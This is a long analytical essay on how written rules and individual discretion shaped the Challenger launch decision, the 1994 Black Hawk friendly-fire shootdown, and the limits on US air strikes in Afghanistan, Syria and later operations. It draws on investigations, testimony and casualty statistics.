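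Their case for launching rested partly on tests in which a ring still sealed after 0.125 inches had been cut out of it, more than twice the worst erosion found in a field joint. They also counted on the secondary ring, although NASA had officially stopped treating it as a dependable backup in 1982. Kilminster rejoined the call at about 11 pm and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

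### No criterion for joint temperature

NASA's launch commit criteria, the written conditions for proceeding with a countdown, set a minimum air temperature of 31°F (−1°C). Mulloy testified that they set no temperature limit for the joints. The air was 36°F when Challenger lifted off, so the launch met that minimum, although the Commission estimated the coldest part of the failed joint at 28°F, give or take five degrees.

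A separate rule required the fuel's average temperature to stay above 40°F. During the break, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, objected that the motor was not qualified below that temperature. Mulloy replied that the figure applied only to the fuel, which was at 55°F. McDonald considered this absurd, because that much fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours in air at 100 below zero.

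Without a written temperature limit for the joints, the engineers had to show that launching was dangerous. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. He realised only days later that the roles had switched that evening. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Feynman noted that nobody could have met that standard, since five of the six field joints held the next day. With a written minimum of 53°F, those who wanted to launch would have had to justify an exception.

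The lack of a written rule also affected who heard about the problem. At about 11:30 pm Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. The forecast exceeded the criteria's advisory limit on weather in the recovery area. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, because no criterion had been broken and he considered the question settled at his level. The next morning an inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the lower part of the right booster. They did not report the reading, because there was no criterion for surface temperature.

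It is harder to say whether a written limit would have stopped the launch. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Commission that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known of such a limit. But he said so after the accident, and Mulloy's six waivers show that a written restriction could be set aside too. By Mulloy's account, a breach of the launch criteria would still have required a waiver, which would probably have brought the argument to Aldrich. The 53°F figure was reasonable. In later small-scale tests of a joint as tight as Challenger's, the rings did not seal consistently without leakage until the temperature reached 55°F.

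### A flawed process, or people following the rules

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process. Aldrich, Thomas and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people deciding would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The House Committee on Science and Technology put more weight on operational pressure, concluding that the push to reach 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launches.

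In her book on the normalization of deviance at NASA, Diane Vaughan found that the managers had followed NASA's own norms and had not knowingly broken any rule. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, uses her term "structural secrecy" for the way NASA's layers of administration kept information from travelling. In her account, the decision on 27 January continued years of accepting damage through official reviews.

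Some of the testimony supports Vaughan. Hardy refused to overrule the contractor and asked for its final recommendation in writing. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have been enough, because conscientious successors following the same procedures could have made the same choice.

Engineers who were there had given evidence against this reading a decade before her book appeared. Boisjoly said that having to prove a launch unsafe was the exact opposite of a normal readiness review, so it is hard to describe the evening as conformity. McDonald had told the NASA managers directly that they were going outside the motor's qualified range, and that he would not want to defend the launch before a board of inquiry. The managers disagreed with his interpretation of the 40°F requirement, but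 he had raised it with them. Marshall's failure to report the launch constraint also breached a written requirement, whether or not anyone noticed at the time.

Vaughan's explanation works better for the years of accepted damage than for the night before the launch. It could explain NASA's response to Thiokol, which was asking to change a limit after 24 flights, because NASA would expect data for any such change. Mulloy reasoned this way. But NASA treated Rockwell, which built the orbiter, similarly on the morning of the launch over ice on the tower, a condition no earlier flight had faced. Rockwell's representatives said they could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly, and NASA went ahead. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and ruled out ice as a cause, but it saw the same demand for proof of danger that Thiokol had faced.

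### What became a rule, and what lasted

NASA took 32 months to redesign and requalify the boosters before the shuttle flew again in September 1988. The Commission came closest to turning an engineer's judgement into a rule when it recommended testing the new joint over its full range of operating conditions, including temperature. Boisjoly had lacked such data the night before the launch, and under the recommendation NASA would have to obtain them before certifying the joint.

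The organisational changes left more to discretion. NASA moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters and created a safety office there. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office never received the direct authority over safety that the Commission had recommended. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

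The Board was investigating the February 2003 loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the external tank struck its wing during launch. It found that inadequate concern about unexpected faults, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had returned by then. The shuttle had flown 87 missions since 1988. Meanwhile, the programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and the space station came to determine the launch schedule. The Board also described a pattern of tolerating foam damage without sufficient engineering justification, much as Marshall had tolerated eroded O-rings.

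The Board did not claim that NASA had returned to managing the shuttle exactly as it did before 1986. Its comparison of the two accidents is also not fully independent of Vaughan's, because she wrote most of the chapter that presents history as a cause of the Columbia accident. The finding that the old practices had returned appears in a different chapter, which traces NASA's budgets, management and launch schedule between the accidents.

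## Local practice in place of procedure in the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. American aircrews there had written rules for almost every stage of a flight, unlike Thiokol's engineers, who had no written temperature limit to cite before the Challenger launch. But some units did not follow the rules, and some had never heard of them.

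The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and its allies began in April 1991, after the Iraqi army crushed a Kurdish revolt and more than half a million Kurds fled. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. Inside this no-fly zone, it set up a smaller security zone closed to all Iraqi forces. Two bases in Turkey were used, Incirlik for the fighters that patrolled the zone and Diyarbakir for the Black Hawks. The Black Hawks carried staff to a coalition office at Zakhu, just inside Iraq, and sometimes on to Kurdish villages. The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, tracked all these flights and directed them by radio.

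According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, crews had flown more than 50,000 hours in the operation without a major accident.

### Ten minutes in the no-fly zone

Thomas Owskey set out the timeline in *Fratricide* (1996), a paper for the US Army War College. The helicopters left Zakhu at about 10:50 local time for Irbil, a town much deeper in the zone. Two F-15s entered at 11:20 to search for Iraqi aircraft, and neither pilot knew the helicopters were there.

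Within about three minutes, the lead pilot's radar detected a low, slow-moving contact 40 miles away. He reported it to an AWACS controller, who replied that his screen showed nothing there. The pilot queried the contact electronically without success and reported it again at 20 miles, and this time the controller confirmed a radar return. Both pilots then flew past to look. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Hinds, Russian-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. At 11:30 each F-15 fired one missile.

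### Fighters were supposed to enter first

The Airspace Control Order, the operation's rulebook for aircrews, barred every aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it. But Black Hawk crews regularly flew to Zakhu without waiting for that search and without fighter cover, even on days when no fighters flew. This suited their work because Zakhu was only about six miles inside Iraq and requests for transport often came at short notice.

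Sources differ on whether the helicopter crews were breaking the rule. The Air Force lawyer Dawn Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, cites two of their officers, who testified that they had not known the rule applied to them. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, report that the helicopters had an official exception. Either way, staff at several levels of the task force knew what the helicopters were doing. The task force's commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, had told the crews not to fly without AWACS cover, but he testified that he never addressed fighter cover.

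The lead F-15 pilot testified that he expected to see no friendly aircraft, because the order said that his flight would be first in. Nobody had told the F-15 pilots that the helicopters did not follow this rule, so their presence looked suspicious to him.

The daily flight schedule could have shown him his mistake, but it listed the helicopters only as flying "as required", with no times or routes. The summary sheet that pilots carried in the cockpit left them out. The F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' flight plans because its pilots sometimes flew low and feared a collision. The F-15 pilots stayed high and had less reason to ask. Pilkington, who also flew F-16s, saw the helicopter flights at that squadron's briefings and assumed that every squadron received the same information.

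### Identification codes and radio frequencies

Each coalition aircraft carried a transponder, a device that answers electronic queries with codes. Crews were supposed to change one of these codes, called Mode I, when they crossed from Turkey into the zone. The Black Hawk pilots kept the Turkish code because they did not know the zone had its own. Nobody on the AWACS told them to change it, partly because many AWACS crew members did not know this was their job. The mistake had done no visible harm on short trips to Zakhu.

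The president of the Air Force's accident board said the F-15s failed to get a Mode I reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. But an Air Force task force later found, and GAO agreed, that on some of the settings the lead pilot described, his equipment should have shown a reply whatever code the helicopters were using. He also tried an encrypted code, Mode IV, which should have been the same for every coalition aircraft. He saw a friendly response for about a second and then nothing, and attributed this to a fault in his equipment. Investigators never explained what he saw. The wrong code may therefore have mattered less than it first appeared.

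The helicopter crews also stayed on the radio frequency for flights to and from the zone, although the order required them to switch to the zone's own frequency, so they could not hear the F-15 pilots discussing them. This habit, too, came from short trips across the border, but Pilkington testified that he had also heard it described as a safety measure, because the fighters used anti-jamming radios that the helicopters lacked. The order required fighter pilots to switch off the anti-jamming mode for certain aircraft types, but Black Hawks were not among them. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the helicopter crews could not have talked to the F-15s even on the right frequency.

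Helicopter pilots later testified that they had complained in October 1993 about fighters locking radar onto them too often, and had said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters. They got suitable radios only after the shootdown.

### The controllers aboard the AWACS

One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and a second took over once they were inside it. But the en-route controller kept helicopters even inside the zone, probably because two handovers seemed wasteful for a flight that barely crossed the border. No written procedure covered helicopters, so AWACS crews had adapted what they did for jets.

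The arrangement worked while the helicopters stayed near Zakhu. On 14 April the pilots told the en-route controller that they were going to "Lima", a code name for a town. He did not recognise the name or look it up, and thought they were still close to the border. Mountains then blocked the helicopters' signals. At 11:21, one minute after the F-15s arrived, a controller assumed that they had landed and removed the helicopters' symbol from the screens.

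The Black Hawks' friendly signals reappeared about seven minutes before the shooting and were continuous for two minutes, until the F-15s were too close for the AWACS crew to tell the aircraft apart on the screen. The zone controller had told the lead pilot "hits there", meaning a radar return. Eflein cites evidence that the controller may have had a friendly signal on his screen at the time, in which case the correct phrase was "paints there". It was the controller's first mission in an operational theatre and the crew's first day working together. The crew had trained for the mission in one simulator session instead of the required two, and some members had missed it.

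The operation's leaders knew that practice in the zone had moved away from what crews learned in the United States, so they put experienced instructors on each new crew's first flight to explain how things were done there. During this flight, one instructor was taking a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

### A few seconds to look

The rules required the pilots to identify an aircraft positively before firing. The unclassified guidance that Eflein quotes called for using any means available, including sight, but set no distance, speed or number of passes. The lead pilot flew by at 450 knots, about 1,000 feet to the left of a helicopter flying at 130 knots. He was overtaking it by roughly 540 feet per second and, by his own account, looked at it for three to four seconds. He had reason to be quick because he was flying below the hilltops and was worried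 about gunfire from the ground.

Neither pilot had practised much at identifying helicopters by sight. Their training pictures of Black Hawks were Army photographs taken from the ground, and none showed the external fuel tanks the helicopters carried that day. From behind, the tanks looked like the Hind's weapon mounts. The pilots should have been able to tell the helicopters apart by colour, because Black Hawks were dark green and Iraqi Hinds were desert tan, but nobody had taught them the difference.

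The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman had passed about 2,000 feet away and could not tell. He answered "tally two", meaning he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation. The wingman later told GAO that they should have made another pass.

### What the rules left to the lead pilot

The operation's rules of engagement let pilots destroy any Iraqi military aircraft without medical markings north of the 36th parallel, even if it had done nothing hostile. According to Eflein, pilots did not need clearance from the AWACS and did not have to warn the target. Leveson and colleagues, however, say that the airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS, had to approve the missile launch. The order's wording, as GAO quotes it, fits Eflein's reading better. Pilots had to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft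 to this officer as soon as possible, and he could call off an attack, but the passage does not require them to wait for his permission.

The lead pilot never made the report. The officer had followed the intercept over the radio and testified that the speed of the attack surprised him.

The rules allowed the pilots to shoot but did not oblige them to. The lead pilot could have made a second pass or followed the helicopters while he asked questions, but he seems not to have seen shooting as a choice. He testified that once he was sure they were Hinds, "the next step was to shoot them down". Yet he did not consider them a threat, and they were flying away from the Kurdish security zone. The mission director, an officer on the ground, told GAO that the F-15s had time to return to Turkey, refuel and catch the helicopters before they left the no-fly zone.

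Other operations left pilots less discretion. In Bosnia they had to warn an intruder repeatedly and get permission by radio from headquarters in Italy. Pilkington favoured more restraint than his rules required. The commander of the helicopter detachment testified that Pilkington used to tell the people he flew with that helicopters posed no threat and that pilots never had to fire on one. Pilkington had the authority to make this a formal rule but did not, so it remained a discretionary limit that people learned of only by flying with him.

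The operational pressure on the pilots came mainly from competition. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only fighter shootdown and all of those in Bosnia, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. Pilkington believed this explained some of the haste, since the F-15 pilots would have lost their chance at a shootdown if they had called the chain of command. His opinion should be treated with some caution because the Air Force disciplined him too.

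The evidence that the F-15 pilots resented being held back is firmer. About a week earlier, the officer serving as airborne command element had ordered other F-15 pilots to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft because he judged that it was outside the zone and might be bait for a trap. They ignored several calls before obeying. That evening, several F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of air operations then told the F-15s' representative that this officer's word was final. GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who also commanded the squadron, was at that meeting, but officials said the whole fighter community had heard about the incident.

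### Snook and Leveson on the cause

Scott Snook built his theory of practical drift on this case. According to Princeton University Press, which published his book, he explains the shootdown separately at the individual, group and organisational levels, then uses practical drift to connect them.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control. For each level of an organisation, she asks what must never happen, who was supposed to prevent it, what those people believed and what feedback they received. At Pilkington's level, someone had to make sure that Army and Air Force procedures fitted together and that crews followed them. Pilkington thought this was happening. He often rode in the helicopters and believed that the AWACS was tracking them properly, but he had no formal system of checks through which he could have learned otherwise.

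Leveson and colleagues accept that working habits drifted towards efficiency, but they dispute some of Snook's explanations. Snook attributes the missed handover partly to a failed computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues reply that en-route controllers normally kept the helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side. Snook also attributes the pilots' quick actions to reflexes drilled in training, while Leveson and colleagues think the reason may never be known. The pilots were facing possible homicide charges when they gave their explanations, and their accounts changed within a week.

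Accounts of the shootdown disagree about how good the written procedures were. If the procedures were sound and practice drifted away from them, commanders should regularly compare the two and close any gaps. Leveson and colleagues also want such monitoring, but they argue that several procedures were missing or incompatible. Besides enforcing the existing ones, commanders would have had to write handover rules for helicopters, provide compatible radios and send every squadron the same schedule.

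Owskey puts more weight on discipline and wants commanders to enforce the rules without exception. He faults the pilots partly because they saw no hostile act before firing, but this argument is weak because the operation's rules of engagement did not require a hostile act.

### One trial and an acquittal

The accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks. In May 1994 it blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the pilots misidentifying the helicopters. The Air Force then considered charges against 14 officers through two commands.

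The command that examined the AWACS officers gathered new testimony and charged five of them with dereliction of duty. Only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the controllers, went to trial, and a court-martial acquitted him in June 1995. The other command gave the pilots' case to the head of their own fighter wing, who relied on the board's evidence and took no new testimony. He charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty but did not charge the lead pilot. After a hearing, the investigating officer recommended dropping the charges, reasoning that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered him. Both pilots received letters of reprimand.

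In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing on the shootdown, the Air Force chief of staff added penalties. He found that some officers' performance reviews did not reflect their failures, and he placed critical letters in the files of seven of them, including Pilkington. He also barred the two pilots from flying for three years and three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least as long.

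### Eroded restraint or unconnected rules

Most of the helicopters' departures from procedure do not look like erosion. Showing that a limit eroded requires evidence that people once kept it, and there is no sign that the Black Hawk pilots ever used the zone's code or waited for the fighters. The trouble began in September 1991, when the coalition withdrew most of its ground troops and the officer who coordinated helicopter flights with the jets left with them. Nobody took over his job, and the July 1991 operations plan was still in force, without an update, on the day of the shootdown.

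Practical drift fits the AWACS crews better. They knew how to hand over an aircraft and had probably stopped doing it for helicopters to save effort. The idea may also apply to the F-15 pilots' duty to report. The accident board's legal adviser said that calling the airborne command element "may not have been common practice" by then. Earlier in 1994, the air staff had held a safety meeting because there had been so many close calls and other lapses in flight discipline.

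There is little evidence that the lead pilot's own restraint had eroded. He had once intercepted a United Nations helicopter in Bosnia without shooting it down, but one encounter in another operation does not show that he had a habit of restraint and later lost it. More likely, nobody had asked him for restraint beyond the rules of engagement, which he thought he had satisfied.

Because of poor coordination, the lead F-15 pilot did not know the helicopters were friendly, and his use of discretion left them only eight minutes from his first radar contact. Better coordination would probably have saved them, since a pilot who expects Black Hawks is much less likely to mistake them for Hinds. It is less certain that more patience would have saved them. GAO found it difficult to predict whether a direct call to the airborne command element would have changed the outcome, and the officer in that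 role already knew about the intercept and had been planning for a possible Iraqi trap.

Within a day of the shootdown, commanders changed the coordination by adding helicopter flight times to the daily schedule, and they limited pilots' discretion by restricting the procedures for attacking Iraqi helicopters. Defense Secretary William Perry explained that pilots have more time to think about a helicopter because it flies much more slowly than a jet.

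## Commanders who added their own restrictions in Afghanistan

General Stanley McChrystal put his restrictions in writing, unlike Pilkington in northern Iraq. In July 2009, weeks after taking command of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, he issued a tactical directive that limited air strikes on houses. Officers below him then added stricter limits. Thirteen months after the directive, his successor, General David Petraeus, forbade subordinates to add limits without his approval. His order ended these discretionary limits before they had time to loosen gradually.

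### The directive of July 2009

Taliban fighters often fired from village houses, and air strikes on those houses killed families. According to Type Investigations (2013), three strikes, at Azizabad in 2008 and in Farah and Kunduz provinces in 2009, may together have killed 300 or more civilians. After Azizabad, NATO's command in Afghanistan, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), told troops to limit strikes on housing compounds when the troops were not in imminent danger. At least 26 civilians still died in the Farah strike in May 2009.

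US Central Command found that strike lawful. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reports that the command still recommended tactics that put avoiding civilian casualties first whenever troops faced no direct or imminent threat. McChrystal therefore asked for more restraint in his directive than the law required.

The directive told commanders to "scrutinize and limit" air support against homes and allowed them to bomb residential compounds only under very limited conditions (Garamone, 2009, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*). If Taliban fighters took cover in a house, troops could pull back and wait. Only Afghan forces were to search homes. Before a strike on a compound, troops also had to take precautions such as watching daily life there for 48 hours (Chandrasekaran, 2010, *Petraeus reviews directive meant to limit Afghan civilian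 deaths*). None of this applied to troops in imminent danger, who kept their right of self-defence.

McChrystal's main argument was that the coalition could win its firefights and still lose the war if it alienated the population. Officials said he kept the directive's wording general because nobody could foresee every situation. As a result, much of the directive relied on judgment, even though it was a formal rule.

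### Stricter at every level

Senior officials told Chandrasekaran that commanders at every level below McChrystal had tightened the rules because they feared a violation would end their careers. In spring 2010 an Army brigade near Kandahar required commanders on the scene to get permission from a battalion headquarters before firing mortars or calling in aircraft, except in the most urgent cases of self-defence. The directive did not require this permission.

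Another limit became broader as it was passed down the chain of command. In February 2010, less than six hours before Marines landed by helicopter in the town of Marja, the top operational headquarters ordered that its own staff must clear any strike on a housing compound there, except in self-defence. The regional headquarters changed this to any strike "near" houses before passing the order on.

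Within an hour of the landing, Marine officers watching a drone's video saw suspicious activity around fuel drums in a courtyard. They had intelligence that insurgents planned to use such drums as bombs. The regional command refused a strike because the drums were too close to the house, and refused again when the Marines offered to fire at an angle that would spare the house. At sunrise a Marine unit began to approach the compound, and an officer declared the drums a case of self-defence, an exception to the command's extra limit that let him strike without permission. Three missiles set off a huge fireball.

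In this case practice tightened under pressure, although drift theory predicts that it would loosen. Rasmussen's reasoning about incentives still fits. A staff officer who approved a strike that killed a family could expect an investigation. If he refused the strike, the danger fell on soldiers miles away, and it was hard to prove afterwards that the strike would have helped them.

### Troops who could not get fire support

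At one outpost near Kandahar, soldiers under mortar fire could see their attackers through a high-powered camera. Headquarters, more than 20 miles away, refused to let them fire back because the insurgents were too close to some houses. Nobody was hurt, but one soldier told Chandrasekaran that "you have to think like a lawyer when you're getting shot at".

*Petraeus to face soldier complaints over war rules* (Reid, 2010) reports that an Associated Press journalist in Marja watched a Marine lieutenant plead for an air strike on a compound where he believed a sniper was hiding. His superiors refused because civilians might be inside and the Marines had not seen a muzzle flash. Another lieutenant had almost given up asking for aircraft. In a New York Times article that NBC republished as *General faces unease from 'handcuffed' troops*, soldiers also described patrol leaders who sent men briefly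 into the open to draw fire, so that pilots could see the insurgents shooting and get clearance to attack.

Whether the limits caused soldiers' deaths is disputed. Officials told Chandrasekaran that the military had reviewed every combat death of the past year and found no soldier who died because he was not allowed to protect himself. But in September 2009, at Ganjgal in eastern Afghanistan, a trapped team of advisers repeatedly asked for artillery and air support that did not come in time, and five Americans died. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the battalion headquarters. Both findings can be true, because the directive allowed fire in self-defence but the officers applying it failed to provide it, and a review of the written rules can miss deaths that result from how officers apply them.

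### Petraeus bans further tightening

At his confirmation hearing in June 2010, Petraeus said some leaders were perhaps making the rules "more bureaucratic or more restrictive than necessary", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of General David H. Petraeus* (2010). He then had his top operational commander review the rules, partly by talking to troops around the country.

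Petraeus's own directive replaced McChrystal's on 1 August. ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) reproduces its unclassified portions, which begin, "Subordinate commanders are not authorized to further restrict this guidance without my approval." This took away commanders' usual freedom to tighten the rules for their own troops.

Petraeus did not loosen the central limit. The commander approving a strike had to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not assess the risk, he could not strike, except in two cases involving danger to ISAF or Afghan forces. ISAF kept the details of those exceptions secret. Reports differ on how the limit's scope changed. Ceasefire.ca's *Petraeus tightens rules of engagement*, drawing on TIME magazine, describes a ban that now covered all buildings, tree lines and hillsides. Truthdig's *Petraeus Fires Off First Set of Guidelines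 to Troops in Afghanistan*, quoting the Guardian, reports a clarification for junior officers who had wrongly believed they could never strike abandoned houses. Both could be true if Petraeus wrote some local practices into the directive and rejected others.

This revision was justified by the test of authority, examination and record, but it meant that a colonel who knew displaced families were sheltering in a particular valley now needed a four-star general's approval to make a standing rule about it. He could presumably still refuse any single strike, because the directive told troops to use their best judgement.

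### What happened to civilian deaths

The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths from their air strikes fell from 552 to 359 and then to 171. Chandrasekaran reports that NATO's own count fell 41%, from 332 in the year before McChrystal's directive to 197 in the year after.

The number of American troops roughly tripled between early 2009 and August 2010, so the fall was not due to a smaller war. Other changes, such as more joint operations with Afghan forces, may have contributed. The directive also gave less protection to people outside houses. In Kunduz in September 2009, two months after it took effect, an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers killed dozens of civilians.

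These figures cannot separate the effect of McChrystal's directive from that of the limits his subordinates added. After Petraeus banned those additions, air-strike deaths rose slightly to 187 in 2011 and then fell to 126 in 2012, so ending the extra limits did not return deaths to their earlier level. McChrystal's directive may therefore account for most of the reduction.

### Did restraint reduce attacks?

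McChrystal's strategic argument assumed that killing civilians creates more enemies. Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), using military records of casualties and attacks. Civilians tend to die where fighting is already heavy, so the researchers matched Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence. They then compared what followed in districts where international forces had caused civilian casualties and in districts where they had not.

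A typical incident that caused civilian casualties led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. Civilian casualties elsewhere in the country had no such effect, and violence did not jump immediately. The researchers concluded that the cause was revenge by local people rather than propaganda about distant strikes.

Matching on past violence cannot rule out every other explanation. A new offensive in a district, for instance, could cause both the casualties and the later fighting. The researchers found no similar reaction in Iraq, although Condra and Shapiro did find one there in a 2012 paper. Shaver and Shapiro (2016) used declassified data in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* to show that Iraqis passed fewer tips to coalition forces after those forces had killed civilians.

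If the Afghan estimate is right, restraint protected soldiers as well as civilians. But a platoon that could not get an air strike felt the disadvantage immediately, while the benefit was slightly fewer attacks over the following weeks, perhaps on someone else, so troops had little chance of learning from experience that the limit helped them.

### Later commanders and the relaxation of 2017

The limits lasted as long as each new commander renewed them. General John Allen issued his own version in November 2011, which ISAF (2011) described as "putting his own personal stamp" on the campaign. In June 2012, after a strike killed 18 civilians in Logar province, he banned air strikes on homes except in self-defence as a last resort.

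After NATO's combat mission ended in 2014, American aircraft could generally strike the Taliban only near American or Afghan forces. In October 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress that he had removed this requirement. The table shows the US Air Force's count of weapons released in Afghanistan and the UN mission's count of civilians killed by international air strikes.

| Year | Weapons released | Civilians killed | Deaths per 100 weapons |
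|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,337 | 127 | 9.5 |
| 2017 | 4,361 | 154 | 3.5 |
| 2018 | 7,362 | 393 | 5.3 |
| 2019 | 7,423 | 546 | 7.4 |

Deaths more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2019, while the number of weapons rose more than fivefold. The larger toll therefore came mainly from more bombing, which the relaxation encouraged by making more targets eligible. Deaths per weapon doubled between 2017 and 2019 but stayed below the 2016 level. The doubling could mean that crews took less care or that they struck more populated places.

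The Pentagon's own count is much lower, at 76 civilians killed in all its 2018 operations in Afghanistan, according to Dawn's *US military releases civilian casualty figures for 2018*. A department that relies on its own count has less reason to think that relaxing restrictions went wrong.

### The case for looser rules

Soldiers who wanted looser rules argued that the enemy had adapted and that the limits now protected the Taliban as well as civilians. Taliban fighters fired from inside houses or retreated into them, knowing that aircraft would probably not attack them there. An Army major told the New York Times that firefights used to last about half an hour because the Taliban slipped away before American firepower arrived, but that without that threat they could last for hours.

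Advocates also argue that the person under fire knows most about the situation. One critic quoted by The Washington Times (2013) wanted commanders on the ground to decide, and complained that the military was "using lawyers to make tactical decisions". Fishel and Stein (2017), in *Self-Defense and Strategic Direction in the Skies Over Syria*, make a similar case for aircrews, who may have only seconds to judge an approaching aircraft. They want policymakers to set realistic aims and leave such decisions to the crew.

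The argument from local knowledge is strong for self-defence, which neither directive restricted. It is weaker for a planned strike on a house, where there may be time to find out who is inside. It also supports the officers who tightened McChrystal's rules, because a commander's local knowledge can justify adding limits as well as loosening them.

Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, made the broadest version of the case that September, when he told generals and admirals that he was ending "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement" in favour of maximum lethality and more authority for those fighting.

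### American practice in 2025 and 2026

According to The Intercept (2025), the Trump administration had by then given commanders more freedom to approve air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people they could target. More than a dozen current and former national security staff gave Allam (2026) a similar account for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

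Hegseth also cut the staff who advise commanders on protecting civilians. The Pentagon had published an action plan for this work in 2022 and a formal instruction in 2023. Congress wrote the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which handles training and procedures, into law, according to Hunke of the campaign group Center for Civilians in Conflict. Closing the centre therefore needed approval from Congress, the Daily Herald reported. Hegseth could still shrink it, and its staff fell from 40 to nine, according to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. By mid-2026 the Pentagon's inspector general had described civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive", ProPublica reported.

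Before cutting the civilian protection programme, Hegseth asked his top commanders to choose between losing 65% of the staff, keeping one small central office, and ending the programme. In *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel, 2026), a ProPublica reporter says that all of them opposed cuts and said the programme helped them do their jobs. Hegseth made the decision openly and from the top, so it does not count as drift. But an examination of risk should justify a revision, and the commanders' answers weighed against this one.

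The Pentagon counted two civilians killed by US operations in 2024 and 153 in 2025, all 153 of them in three strikes in Yemen in April. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, puts the toll of that Yemen campaign at 208. Neither figure includes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. In February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to reports that Senator Reed's office called credible in its *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* (2026).

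The cuts may have contributed to these deaths, but it is impossible to tell from the figures how much. The United States bombed Yemen far more heavily in spring 2025 than the year before, and a few strikes account for the whole official toll. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm, though some of those officials may have helped build the programme.

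In August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration. The next month a multinational group on protecting civilians, which the United States had co-founded, met at NATO headquarters without an American delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

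## The self-defence exception in strikes on Islamic State

McChrystal and Petraeus both let troops in Afghanistan call in air strikes when they were in imminent danger. American forces had the same right in the war against Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014. Officials told reporters in 2021 that a secret American unit in Syria had come to claim self-defence for most of its strikes. The written safeguards for ordinary strikes stayed in force, but they applied to a shrinking share of the bombs.

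### Two routes to a strike

Before a deliberate strike, drones watched the target, sometimes for days or weeks, while analysts tried to tell fighters from civilians. The team had to estimate the harm to civilians using a method set by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Lawyers working with the team checked the rules, and a commander with authority over targets decided whether to strike. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who directed strikes, writes in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022) that approval could take hours, days or weeks.

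A self-defence strike skipped most of this process. The right of self-defence in the standing rules of engagement also covers designated partners. In Syria the main partner was the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), which did the ground fighting. If SDF fighters came under attack, the American commander supporting them could send in an aircraft without waiting for the analysts and lawyers.

Bryant stresses that the commander still had to identify the target positively and reduce the risk to civilians. But the commander had to make both judgments in minutes, with little outside review before the strike.

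### Talon Anvil

Task Force 9, a classified special operations unit, ran the American side of the ground war in Syria. The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) reports that by late 2018 the task force claimed self-defence for about 80% of the air strikes it called in. Yet its soldiers mostly advised the SDF and usually stayed well behind the front.

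The newspaper revealed the task force's strike cell, Talon Anvil, a month later. About 20 people, mostly from the Army's Delta Force, worked around the clock picking targets from drone video. In Fresh Air's radio interview *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, said the cell turned to the self-defence exception because the commanders who approved deliberate strikes too often told it to wait or refused.

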